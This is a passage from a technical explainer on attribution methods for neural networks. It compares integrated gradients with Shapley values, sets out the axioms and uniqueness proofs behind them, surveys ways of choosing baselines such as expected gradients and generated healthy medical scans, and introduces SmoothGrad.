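Their example is $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). The function could count the pairs in a pile of $x_1$ left gloves and $x_2$ right gloves. Along the straight line from baseline to input, $x_1$ is the smaller number, so the gradient is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, and integrated gradients gives (1, 0). The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the features can change from baseline to input. In each order, the first feature to change adds nothing and the second adds 1, so the average is (½, ½).

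Sundararajan and colleagues called the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective". Integrated gradients credits the left gloves, which are the bottleneck, because only another left glove would make another pair. The Shapley value credits both kinds of glove because there would be no pairs if either kind were missing.

The same function shows a weakness of integrated gradients. At (1, 1.01) all the credit goes to $x_1$, and at (1.01, 1) all of it goes to $x_2$, although the two inputs are almost identical. The Shapley value is close to (½, ½) at both points. Lundstrom and colleagues prove in general that integrated gradients attributions can change sharply with small changes in the input when a network contains ReLUs or maximum functions, and that the attributions change at a limited rate if the model's gradient does.

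Sundararajan and Najmi compare integrated gradients with the Shapley value on $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at (5, 1), where the output rises from 0 at the baseline to 216. Integrated gradients gives 180 and 36, in the same 5:1 ratio as the features, while the Shapley value gives 170 and 46. The methods differ here but are closely related. If one divides each feature's distance from the baseline into many small steps and computes Shapley values with every step as a separate player, the total for each feature approaches its integrated gradients attribution as the steps shrink, provided that the function is smooth. This happens because almost all random orders of the steps stay near the straight line from the baseline to the input, which is the path integrated gradients uses.

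Integrated gradients and the Shapley value each satisfy an axiom that the other violates. Integrated gradients satisfies proportionality, which requires attributions to be proportional to the features' values when the baseline is zero and the model depends only on the sum of the features. The Shapley value violates it in the cube example, where it attributes 170 and 46 to features with values 5 and 1.

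Demand monotonicity requires that if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature in the input never lowers its attribution. Integrated gradients violates this axiom. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with $x_2 = 1$, raising $x_1$ from 0.9 to 1.1 cuts its attribution from 0.9 to 0, because $x_2$ is now the smaller input and determines the output.

Sundararajan and Najmi stated two uniqueness results that share four axioms: linearity, sensitivity (b), affine scale invariance and symmetry. Adding proportionality singles out integrated gradients, and adding demand monotonicity singles out the Shapley value with a baseline. On this account, no method satisfies all six axioms.

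For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, switching the features one at a time takes 10,000 runs of the network for even one ordering, while integrated gradients typically needs a few hundred at most. The partly switched images also mix pixels from the photograph with pixels from the baseline, which the straight line avoids. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that such unfamiliar images would distort the attributions.

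### One formula, many Shapley values

People often cite the Shapley value's uniqueness theorem in favour of SHAP. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that the theorem cannot determine which version of SHAP to use. It guarantees a unique fair division for a given game, but each version defines a different game because it treats missing features differently. Baseline Shapley gives missing features their baseline values. Another version averages over random baselines, and a third, conditional expectations, averages the model's output over the data that match the known features.

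The version with conditional expectations can credit a feature that the model ignores. Suppose the data contain two equally common rows, (1, 1) and (1, 2), and one very rare row, (5, 5), while the model returns the square of the second feature. The average output is about 2.5, and the output for the rare row is 25. Learning that either feature is 5 identifies the row and therefore the output, so each feature gets half of the 22.5 difference, or 11.25, although the model never uses the first. Baseline Shapley would give the first feature zero. The 11.25 reflects how much knowing the first feature helps an observer predict the output, and it would mislead an auditor who wants to know what the model uses.

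Sundararajan and Najmi found the same thing on a standard dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten features. They trained a linear model that gave weight only to body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. The conditional version gave nonzero attributions to the other seven features. When they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, so that no two patients shared a value, all ten features got identical attributions. Treating nearby values as equal reduces the problem, but the results then depend on how close values must be to count as equal.

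They also report that this version breaks linearity, but their example works only because they change which features are players from one model to the next. For the model $x_2^2$, they leave the first feature out of the game, so the second gets the full 22.5. If both features are in the game for every model, linearity holds. The second feature then gets 11.25 for $x_2^2$, 2 for $x_1$, and 13.25 for their sum.

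Sundararajan and Najmi also correct the theorem in which Lundberg and Lee derived SHAP from three properties. They show that the three properties don't single out SHAP unless symmetry is added. For example, a method that reveals the features in one fixed order and credits each with the resulting change satisfies all three. If the model multiplies three features that are each almost always 0 in the data but equal 1 in the input, this method gives nearly all the credit to the last feature in the order.

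### Other paths that preserve symmetry

Lerma and Lucas showed in 2021 that the theorem about the straight line is false as stated. Symmetry preservation constrains the path only when two interchangeable features have equal baseline values and equal input values. The 2017 proof uses a baseline of all zeros and an input of all ones, where every pair of features meets this condition. Two pixels in a real photograph usually differ in brightness, and the axiom then allows the path to curve.

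Their counterexample is a straight line plus a bend, whose size depends on how much the two features differ. The bend vanishes whenever the axiom applies. They meant the path to be monotone, but between (0, 0) and (1, 3) it starts by moving both features below zero. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a counterexample for features between 0 and 1 that is monotone:

$$\gamma_i(t) = x'_i + (x_i - x'_i)\,t^{(x_i - x'_i)^2}$$

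Each feature's curve depends on the distance it travels, so features that travel the same distance move together and the path preserves symmetry. For the function $x_1x_2$, going from (0, 0) to (1, ½), this path gives 0.4 to $x_1$ and 0.1 to $x_2$, while integrated gradients gives 0.25 to each.

Lerma and Lucas called their own path artificial and saw no reason to replace the straight line with it. But people have designed other curved paths for practical purposes. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) proves that its path, which adapts to the model, also preserves symmetry.

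Lundstrom and Razaviyayn tried a stronger version of the axiom, but it does not repair the theorem because it still allows paths that are not straight. The stronger axiom requires that, whenever two features are interchangeable in the model, swapping their values in both the baseline and the input also swaps their attributions, even if those values are unequal. A method can satisfy this requirement by taking a detour for one pair of baseline and input and the mirror-image detour for the swapped pair.

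### Borrowed theorems and different functions

Applying Friedman's theorem to neural networks is also a problem because the theorem is about cost sharing, where costs never fall when demand rises and cost shares are never negative. A neural network's score can fall when a pixel gets brighter, and attributions are often negative. Lundstrom and colleagues examined these differences in 2022 and concluded that the theorem does not carry over.

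The counterexample uses the function $x_1x_2$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 0). The path goes from the baseline up to (0, 1), across to (1, 1) and down to (1, 0). On the second segment, $x_2$ is 1 and $x_1$ rises by 1, so $x_1$ gets an attribution of 1. On the third, $x_1$ is 1 and $x_2$ falls by 1, so $x_2$ gets −1. This method satisfies implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and completeness, but no average of monotone paths can produce it. Features only increase along a monotone path between these points, and $x_1x_2$ doesn't decrease when either feature increases in this region, so neither feature could get a negative attribution.

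The same detour shows that completeness alone does not imply sensitivity (a). For $x_1 - x_1x_2$, the output rises from 0 to 1 and only $x_1$ differs from its baseline value, yet the path attributes 0 to $x_1$ and the full 1 to $x_2$.

Economists did not need a separate rule to exclude non-monotone paths, because these can give negative shares and a cost-sharing method, by definition, cannot. For neural networks, the four axioms do not exclude them. Lundstrom and colleagues left open whether every method that satisfies the four axioms is an average over paths, monotone or not.

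They found the same error in two other papers. For the axioms in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, they constructed a path that goes once around the unit square and then along the diagonal. They stretched this path to fit each pair of baseline and input, so that the method doesn't depend on the units. For $x_1x_2^2$ at (1, 1), the method gives attributions of (−2/3, 5/3), although no monotone path would give a negative attribution there.

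Sundararajan and Najmi tried to connect feature attribution to cost sharing by writing any attribution problem as the difference of two cost-sharing problems, using only linearity and affine scale invariance. Lundstrom and colleagues gave a counterexample, a method for one-feature models that reports the change in output with its sign reversed. The method satisfies both axioms, but it assigns a negative share of a rising cost, so it does not solve either cost-sharing problem.

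### Non-decreasing positivity

The repair is to add one more axiom, non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no feature gets a negative attribution if the output never falls as any feature moves from its baseline value towards its input value. This is easy to accept, since none of the features lowers the output.

With non-decreasing positivity, Friedman's theorem works for models that can fall as well as rise. Lundstrom and colleagues first shift and flip the features so that the baseline is zero and the input is not negative. Then they add a linear function steep enough to make the sum non-decreasing. Non-decreasing positivity makes the method treat this sum as a cost-sharing method would, so Friedman's theorem applies. Linearity then lets them subtract the linear function. They conclude that a method satisfies completeness, linearity, sensitivity (b) and non-decreasing positivity exactly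 when it is an average of monotone path methods. They prove this for smooth models and extend it to networks with ReLUs, as long as the paths do not run along kinks.

The new axiom excludes paths that turn back. These are useful inside networks, where a hidden unit's activity can rise and fall while the input moves along a straight line, but excluding them matters little for attributions to the input features. The result also allows a large family of methods, including both integrated gradients and the Shapley value.

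### Four ways to single out integrated gradients

Getting from that family to a single method takes stronger axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove four theorems, each with a different set.

| Axioms that do most of the work | Other conditions | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry preservation, affine scale invariance | The method uses one monotone path | Smooth models and ReLU networks |
| Proportionality, affine scale invariance | Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity | Smooth models and ReLU networks |
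| Symmetric monotonicity | Linearity, completeness, sensitivity (b); also non-decreasing positivity if the network has ReLUs | Smooth models and ReLU networks |
| A fixed rule for products of powers, continuity | None | Smooth models only |

The theorem with symmetry preservation corrects the 2017 claim. If every feature differs from its baseline, a change of units can turn the baseline into all zeros and the input into all ones. Under affine scale invariance, the attributions must stay the same after this change, so the path must have the same shape for every baseline and input. When the baseline is all zeros and the input is all ones, symmetry preservation means that the features must change together, so the path is the diagonal. Converting back to the original units turns the diagonal into the straight line from the baseline to the input. The curved path with the exponent violates affine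 scale invariance because its shape changes with the units. The theorem still assumes that the method uses a single path. Without that assumption, the Shapley value would also qualify, because it satisfies both axioms.

Proportionality removes the need for this assumption. The axiom was originally about investment. If a return depends only on the total amount invested, each investor should receive a payout in proportion to their contribution. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that this makes more sense for sharing costs than for explaining models. Few networks depend only on the sum of their inputs, but proportionality for those few, together with linearity and the other axioms, determines the attributions for all other networks.

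Symmetric monotonicity compares attributions per unit of distance from the baseline. It applies to a feature $i$ in one model and a feature $j$ in the same or another model. If the output never rises faster with $i$ than with $j$ anywhere between baseline and input, then $i$ must not get a larger attribution per unit than $j$. A feature that equals its baseline value must get zero. In $(x_1 + x_2)^3$, the two rates are equal everywhere, so the attributions per unit must be equal. At (5, 1), integrated gradients gives 180/5 = 36 for $x_1$ and 36/1 = 36 for $x_2$, while the Shapley value gives 34 and 46 per unit. This is probably the most persuasive of the four sets of axioms for someone who thinks of attribution as adding up rates of change, but someone who cares more about which features are necessary has little reason to accept it.

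The last theorem starts from products of powers. For $x_1^{100}x_2$ with a baseline of zeros and both features equal to 2, the output is $2^{101}$. The Shapley value splits this equally. Integrated gradients gives $x_1$ a hundred times as much as $x_2$, in proportion to the number of times each factor appears. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find the equal split naive, although setting either feature to zero would make the output zero.

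Their axiom requires the 100:1 split, and the corresponding split for every other product of powers. The continuity axiom extends this to any function that such products can approximate through a Taylor series. Assuming both axioms is close to assuming the answer, because together they state what integrated gradients does to each product. The theorem does not cover ReLUs, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also show that replacing each ReLU with increasingly close smooth approximations gives attributions that converge to those of the original network, as long as the straight line does not run along kinks.

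Economists have proved that no cost-sharing method can have every desirable property. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think the same probably holds for attribution, so they do not conclude that integrated gradients is the best method. They recommend using their theorems to judge where integrated gradients is suitable, and they expect other axioms to favour other methods. Some later proofs show conflicts between these axioms and other properties people want from an explanation.

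### What follows from uniqueness

A uniqueness theorem shows that anyone who accepts certain axioms must use a certain method. This is useful in a dispute because people can debate a specific question, such as whether attributions should be proportional, instead of arguing vaguely about which attribution map looks better. The theorem does not show that users can answer their own questions with the resulting numbers.

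With one left glove and three right gloves, a user might ask which kind to buy more of. The answer is left gloves, which happens to match integrated gradients' credit of 1 for the left glove and 0 for the right gloves. Another user might ask which kind they could throw away without losing the pair. The answer is neither, even though the right gloves get zero credit. The axioms and the theorem hold in both cases.

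Integrated gradients also does not always show how the output would change if a feature moved from its present value. In the saturated example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, the feature gets the full credit of 1, as completeness requires, but raising it or lowering it to 1.5 would not change the output. None of the axioms requires an attribution to match the effect of such a change.

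## Choosing the baseline

A neural network can't leave out a feature the way a Shapley game can leave out a player. An image classifier, for example, needs a number for every pixel, so someone has to choose which number means that a pixel is missing. The baseline is the input made up of these chosen values, and researchers call the idea behind it missingness.

Sundararajan and colleagues advised developers to check that the model's score at the baseline is close to zero. By completeness, the attributions then add up to roughly the score for the input, so users can read them as shares of that score without thinking about the baseline. For text, the team suggested an embedding of all zeros as the counterpart of the black image.

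### Completeness holds for every baseline

Many baselines can satisfy this rule and still give different attributions. For $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$ at the input (1, 3), the baseline (0, 0) gives each feature 1.5. With the baseline (1, 0), $x_1$ already has its final value, so it gets 0. The gradient for $x_2$ equals $x_1$, which stays at 1 along the line, so $x_2$ gets 3 × 1 = 3. The baseline (0, 3) gives 3 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$.

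For all three baselines, the attributions add up to 3 and the model's score at the baseline is 0, so neither completeness nor the near-zero rule settles which one to use. Each baseline corresponds to a different question. With (1, 0), the user is asking what the rise in $x_2$ contributed when $x_1$ was already 1.

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) describes setting the baseline explicitly as a possible advantage, because doing so states the question the attribution should answer. Sarpong and Commey argue that every additive attribution method compares the prediction with some reference, even an unstated one, and they ask researchers to report which reference they used.

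### Features that match the baseline

A feature at its baseline value gets zero attribution, so with a black baseline, black pixels get none even when they make up the object. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows this for a photograph of a killer whale, where the attribution map leaves out the black parts of the animal. A baseline of another colour causes the same problem for pixels of that colour.

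The article also gives a medical example. Suppose a model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient's reading is 0, which would be fatal. With a baseline of zeros, blood sugar gets an attribution of zero. The formula is meant to give no credit to a missing feature, which this baseline represents as 0, but 0 is also a real and alarming blood sugar reading.

Pixels that nearly match the baseline have a milder form of the same problem. Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2024), in *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations*, point out that with a black baseline, a dark pixel gets a noticeable attribution only if its gradient is disproportionately large. In their examples, the attribution maps missed the dark hull of a boat and the top of a boot.

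In some medical images, dark areas are signs of disease. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, give the example of a pneumothorax, or air around a collapsed lung, which can appear as a dark region on a chest X-ray. They also give the example of manometry, a recording of pressure in the oesophagus during swallowing, where an absence of pressure can be a sign of illness. A baseline of zeros reduces the attribution given to the pixels that a doctor would look for.

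An average baseline has the same problem. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* tests one on the Lorenz-63 system, three equations whose solutions loop around two lobes. With the mean state as the baseline, all three variables had little importance around the centre of the pattern. The study also warns that a mean state may never occur in reality, which is often the case when there are many variables.

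Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, defend the black image as a baseline. They argue that people who describe a picture are implicitly comparing it with an all-black one, and that people and models both work from pixel values, whose natural reference is zero. An object detector still reports boxes and class scores for a black image, so they use these as the baseline outputs. This makes the accounting consistent, but the whale's black pixels still get no credit. The argument also depends on the colour encoding. Many image pipelines subtract the average colour first, so an input of zeros is a shade of grey.

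### Four alternatives for images

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compares four baselines that are not a single colour.

| Baseline | How to make it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum distance | Move each pixel value to the end of its range that is farther away | The result still contains a lot of information about the image |
| Blurred | Replace each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings | Pixels that resemble their neighbours may get too little credit |
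| Uniform noise | Draw each pixel value at random from the valid range | Some pixels match the input by chance and lose their credit |
| Gaussian noise | Add bell-curve noise to the image and keep the values in range | Pixels can match by chance here too, especially if the noise is weak |

The maximum distance baseline guarantees that no pixel matches the input, but it is a crude negative of the photograph and hardly represents missing information. A blurred image is closer to what people mean by missing detail, but it gives more attribution to edges and fine texture because blurring barely changes smooth surfaces. Choi and colleagues found that a blurred baseline gave no meaningful map when the input itself was blurry.

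Averaging the attributions over many random baselines makes the result depend much less on any single baseline. With Gaussian noise, the averaged formula closely resembles SmoothGrad, a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of an image.

The Distill article then ranks the pixels of 1,000 correctly classified photographs using each baseline, replaces the highest-ranked pixels and measures how far the class score falls. Uniform noise and baselines drawn from the training images did better than most others. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test replaced pixels with blurred ones, which suggests that a test can favour a baseline that represents missing pixels in the same way as the test. In a second test, which removed a box around the centre of each map, all the baselines did about equally well and only slightly better than a random map. Objects tend to be in the middle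 of photographs, so even a random map has its centre in roughly the right place.

Judging the maps by eye is also unreliable. The article uses handwritten digits altered so that the brightness of the top left corner encodes the correct answer. A network trained on these images was over 99% accurate, and removing the corner showed that it relied heavily on that patch. A simple edge detector produced maps that traced the digits, as a person would expect. Attributions with training images as baselines correctly highlighted the corner, although these maps looked wrong. The article does not name a best baseline.

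### Expected gradients

*FRInGe* (2026), which proposes a variant of integrated gradients, groups the usual remedies for dependence on the baseline into averaging over baselines, building sets of them and weighting the candidates. The best-known form of averaging is expected gradients, which Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, introduced. Instead of choosing one baseline, they average integrated gradients over baselines drawn from a distribution $D$, usually the training data:

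$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. The integral is itself an average over values of $\alpha$ spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the two averages combine into one:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

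The method is practical because a program can estimate the attributions by sampling. It draws a training example as the baseline and a random value of $\alpha$, calculates the gradient at the single point they determine, and multiplies it by the difference between the input and the baseline. It repeats this $k$ times and averages the results, which takes $k$ gradient calculations. Running integrated gradients in full with 50 steps for each of 100 baselines would take 5,000.

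Suppose half the training points are (0, 0) and half are (1, 0). For the product $x_1x_2$ at (1, 3), integrated gradients gives (1.5, 1.5) with baseline (0, 0) and (0, 3) with baseline (1, 0), so expected gradients gives the average, (0.75, 2.25).

By completeness, the attributions now add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output over the baselines. They explain why this input scored differently from a typical member of $D$, so changing the reference group changes the explanation. A loan applicant would get different attributions when compared with all applicants than when compared with successful ones, even though the model and the application are the same.

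The random draws also slow convergence. The Distill article shows that, for the same number of samples, the sum of the attributions converges more slowly than with integrated gradients.

When the baselines are training images, a black pixel can receive attribution, because most of those images have some other colour at that position. But in a linear model, as with SHAP, each feature's attribution is its weight times its difference from the average, so a feature with an average value gets zero however large its weight is. Although each baseline is a real photograph, the points between it and the input are unrealistic blends of the two images.

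### Too much credit for the background

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Path Integration for Attribution* that expected gradients often gives too much credit to irrelevant background. A random photograph used as a baseline usually differs from the input in the background as well as in the object, so the method multiplies the gradients of background pixels by a nonzero difference too.

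To fix this, they draw baselines only from training images for which the network's outputs resemble its output for the input. They sorted the training images by output into nine clusters for one network and seven for another. They compared the methods on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, with 20 gradient calculations per photograph. One test adds pixels back in order of attribution, and a method scores higher if the network's score recovers faster. On the network ResNet-34, integrated gradients scored 0.489, expected gradients 0.526 and the new method 0.547. In the matching deletion test, where lower is better, the new method barely differed from expected gradients (0.257 against 0.259).

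The team also make a more basic argument against distant baselines. Their example is a function that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both features are at most 1, and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. At (1.5, 1.5), the weight of $x_1$ is three times that of $x_2$. But with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients attributes 2.5 to $x_1$ and 3.5 to $x_2$, because two thirds of the line from the baseline to the input lies where $x_2$ has the larger weight. At (4, 4), $x_1$ gets 10 and $x_2$ gets 6.

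Yang and colleagues call these results misleading, but that depends on what the user wants to know. If the question is how the score rose from 0 to 6, $x_2$ did contribute more. A baseline close to the input would recover the 3:1 ratio, but only because the method then approximates the gradient times the distance from the baseline to the input. In a saturated network, those gradients are zero, which is the problem integrated gradients was meant to avoid.

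### Sampling baselines from the line itself

Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, keep a single starting baseline $x'$ and draw further baselines from the straight line between it and the input. If a baseline lies a fraction $s$ of the way along, integrated gradients adds up only the gradients from $s$ to 1. A gradient at $\alpha$ therefore counts for every baseline that lies before it. If the baselines are spread evenly, the proportion before $\alpha$ is $\alpha$ itself, and the average is

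$$\mathrm{PSIG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \alpha\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The calculation requires no random sampling, so it takes the same amount of computation as ordinary integrated gradients. The attributions add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output along the line.

Kamalov and colleagues prove that if the gradients contain independent random noise, the new method reduces the variance of the attributions to a third. They confirm this in simulations with three small functions of three variables, but do not test a neural network.

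The gain is smaller than it seems because the weighting shrinks the attributions as well as the noise. When the gradient is constant, each attribution falls to half its former value, but the typical size of the noise falls only to about 0.58 of its own, so the noise grows relative to the attribution.

The weighting also emphasises the end of the line nearest the input, where image networks tend to be saturated. For $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the path-sampled version gives the feature an attribution of 0.25 instead of 1. Because the factor $x_i - x'_i$ remains, black pixels still receive zero attribution if the starting baseline is black.

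### Using attributions during training

Erion and colleagues developed expected gradients partly to influence a network during training. They added a penalty, called an attribution prior, for attributions that conflict with what people know about the task. Using integrated gradients for this would take tens or hundreds of extra gradient calculations at every training step. With expected gradients, one draw per example is enough because the errors average out over many steps. The other examples in the same batch can serve as baselines.

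They tried three priors:

- **Smoothness in images.** The penalty discouraged neighbouring pixels from having very different attributions. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it more than doubled accuracy under heavy noise but cut accuracy on clean images from 93% to 85%. A weaker penalty that cost at most one percentage point still gave a modest improvement under noise.
- **Related genes.** A network predicted how leukaemia patients' cells would respond to drugs. Encouraging related genes to have similar attributions improved its predictions, but a randomly rearranged map of gene relationships gave no benefit.
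- **Few important features.** With only 100 patients to train on, a penalty that concentrated the attributions on a few features improved predictions of ten-year survival, averaged over 200 repetitions.

The same kinds of penalty worked less well in all three cases when applied to plain gradients. This suggests expected gradients captures something about these networks that plain gradients miss. It is only indirect evidence about explanations, because the experiments measured whether the penalty produced a better network, not whether the attributions described an existing network correctly.

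Erion and colleagues compared explanations directly on artificial data with correlated features. Expected gradients outperformed integrated gradients on 17 of 18 measures, usually by a few per cent or less.

### Baselines for tables

Zero and blurred baselines can both be unsuitable for tabular data. If a column uses 0, 1, 2 and 3 as codes for four categories, a baseline of 0 represents one of those categories. Blurring assumes that features have neighbours, but the order of columns is usually arbitrary.

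Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, tested six baselines with integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two versions of SHAP. Their five datasets covered physical activity, card fraud, crime in communities, spam and reoffending. For each combination, they replaced the highest-ranked features with random noise and measured the fall in the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy that suits classes of unequal size. To make blurring possible, they averaged the blur over 1,000 random orders of the columns.

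No baseline was best everywhere. Constant values, blurred inputs, Gaussian noise and averages from the training data generally did well. Uniform noise and maximum distance often barely beat a random ranking, if at all, although uniform noise had done well on photographs. Haug and colleagues suggest that these two baselines produce records unlike any in the data, and that attributions improve as the baseline gets closer to the real distribution.

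Constant baselines may have done well partly because of how the data was prepared. The team had rescaled the continuous columns to an average of zero, so a constant of zero would have been an average record. In raw data, such as blood sugar readings, zero could be an impossible value. The networks also had only one hidden layer, and a deletion test does not account for interactions between features, so the ranking may not carry over to larger models.

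### Baselines made for one input

Another approach is to build a separate baseline for each input by removing only the evidence for the prediction. To do this, Choi and colleagues first change the network's weights slightly in the direction that most worsens its prediction for the image, so that it partly unlearns the image. They then create the baseline by adjusting the image, within a fixed distance, until the original network responds to the adjusted image as the altered network responds to the unadjusted one.

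If a baseline contains no evidence for a class, the network's confidence should rise steadily along the line to the input. Choi and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, where 1 means a steady rise. Across six image networks, ordinary integrated gradients scored between 0.28 and 0.88, and their method scored between 0.89 and 0.99. The measure favors a baseline designed to lower confidence. Tiny changes to an image can lower a network's confidence without removing anything a person can see, so a steady rise does not prove that the baseline lacks the relevant features.

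Geiger and colleagues set stricter requirements for baselines in medicine. The baseline must have a near-neutral score for the disease, look like a plausible scan and stay close to the patient's own scan, so that it shows what that scan would look like without the disease.

They generated these healthy versions with a variational autoencoder (VAE) and a diffusion model. The VAE compresses a scan into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the scan from them. The team adjusted the numbers until the classifier was 99% confident that the rebuilt scan was healthy. The diffusion model adds noise to the scan and then removes the noise while steering towards a healthy image, without using the classifier.

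The tests used 80 manometry recordings, 263 chest X-rays and 277 brain MRI scans on which the diseased region was marked. The table shows the share of the total attribution that fell outside that region, so lower is better.

| Baseline | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 85% | 92% | 65% |
| Blurred scan | 89% | 87% | 81% |
| 50 random training scans | 83% | 92% | 75% |
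| 50 random healthy scans | 82% | 92% | 74% |
| Healthy version from the diffusion model | 75% | 85% | 60% |
| Healthy version from the VAE | 72% | 88% | 61% |

The healthy versions did best overall, and scans of other healthy people were not a good substitute. On chest X-rays, the healthy versions were only slightly better than a blurred scan, and 85% of the attribution still fell outside the marked region. Training the VAE took between half an hour and about an hour per dataset, and the diffusion model took 11 to 41 hours. After training, producing one healthy version took at most about 2.5 seconds on average.

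Geiger and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for their approach. If the healthy version matches the scan everywhere except in the diseased region, every other pixel is identical in the two images and gets no credit. They prove that the possible error shrinks as the baseline approaches this ideal. To test this, they added artificial tumours to healthy brain scans, so that the original scan was the exact healthy version. The maps became steadily worse as they moved the baseline away from it.

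This choice deliberately gives zero attribution to pixels that match the baseline, the same effect that makes a black baseline a problem for a black whale. It can therefore hide a feature the classifier uses. Suppose a classifier relies on a hospital's mark in the corner of an X-ray. If the healthy version keeps the mark, the corner gets zero attribution and the map highlights only the lung. The score would hardly change between the two images, so a user could notice the problem by checking the sum of the attributions, but not by looking at the map alone.

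The generator is only partly responsible for the tidy maps. When Geiger and colleagues used the plain difference between the scan and its healthy version as the map, between 87% and 97% of it fell outside the marked region, so the gradients helped to narrow the map down. But overlap with a doctor's marks measures whether a map is medically plausible, and a classifier may use other parts of the scan. The team acknowledge this possibility. In their deletion tests, even a map restricted to the marked region did not consistently do well.

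## Averaging over noise and regions with SmoothGrad and XRAI

Saliency maps made from gradients usually look speckled, with bright pixels across the background as well as on the object. Changing the baseline of integrated gradients does not remove the speckle. Two methods from Google remove it by averaging. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and XRAI averages attributions over regions of the image.

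### The SmoothGrad formula

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, add random noise to an image, calculate the gradient of the class score, and repeat this with fresh noise. Their saliency map is the average over $n$ noisy copies:

$$\mathrm{SG}_i(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial f\bigl(x+\varepsilon^{(k)}\bigr)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \varepsilon^{(k)} \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

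Each $\varepsilon^{(k)}$ contains one random number per feature, drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$.

The idea rests on a conjecture about where the speckle comes from. Smilkov and colleagues suspect that a network's gradient fluctuates sharply over changes too small for a person to see. Nothing in ordinary training makes the gradient vary smoothly, and every ReLU adds a kink where it can jump. A made-up function with two features shows how this could spoil a map:

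$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 0.01\sin(1000\,x_2)$$

Changing $x_2$ can never move the output by more than 0.02. Yet at (0, 0) the gradient is 1 for $x_1$ and 10 for $x_2$, so the plain gradient ranks $x_2$ first. If $x_2$ rises by about 0.003, its gradient becomes −10. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 covers several of these ripples, so the upward and downward slopes cancel. SmoothGrad therefore gives $x_2$ an attribution near 0 and $x_1$ an attribution of 1.

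The evidence that real networks behave this way came from one pixel of one photograph. Smilkov and colleagues added a single faint pattern of noise to the photograph in small steps. The last image looked the same as the first to a person, and the network classified every image correctly. But the gradients for the pixel's red, green and blue values changed a great deal, even relative to the largest gradient in the image.

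So such fluctuations exist, but evidence from one pixel doesn't establish that they cause most of the speckle. The team called for further evidence and said that the sharper maps might have another cause, such as noise affecting some textures more than others. The conjecture still appears in *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026), a study of weather forecasting models that attributes noisy maps to the same rapid variation, also called the shattered gradients problem.

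### Settings, and a test by eye

Smilkov and colleagues tried different amounts of noise on Inception-v3. A standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values gave the best balance between sharpening the map and keeping the structure of the image, although the ideal amount differed between photographs. The maps hardly changed beyond 50 samples, so SmoothGrad takes about as much computation as integrated gradients with 50 steps. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses nearly the same settings, with about 50 samples and 5% to 20% noise.

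The team had no correct maps to compare the results with, so they judged by eye whether each map highlighted the object rather than the background. In pictures with two objects, they also checked whether the map for each class highlighted the right object. In a random sample of 200 images, they found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those from plain gradients or integrated gradients. Guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps on some images but often failed on images with a uniform background, where SmoothGrad helped most.

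How the maps are drawn also affects a comparison like this. For ImageNet photographs, Smilkov and colleagues displayed absolute values, because a ball can have a negative gradient when it is darker than its background and a positive one when it is brighter. They also capped the highest 1% of values, because a few pixels have gradients so large that the rest of the map can otherwise look almost black.

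Adding noise to the training images also sharpened the maps, and the clearest maps came from using noise in both training and explanation. Training with noise is less useful for explaining an existing model, because it produces a different network.

### A gradient of a smoother model

With enough samples, SmoothGrad gives the exact gradient of another function. Under mild conditions, averaging the gradients is the same as taking the gradient of the average:

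$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\left[\frac{\partial f(x+\varepsilon)}{\partial x_i}\right] = \frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\,\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\bigl[f(x+\varepsilon)\bigr]$$

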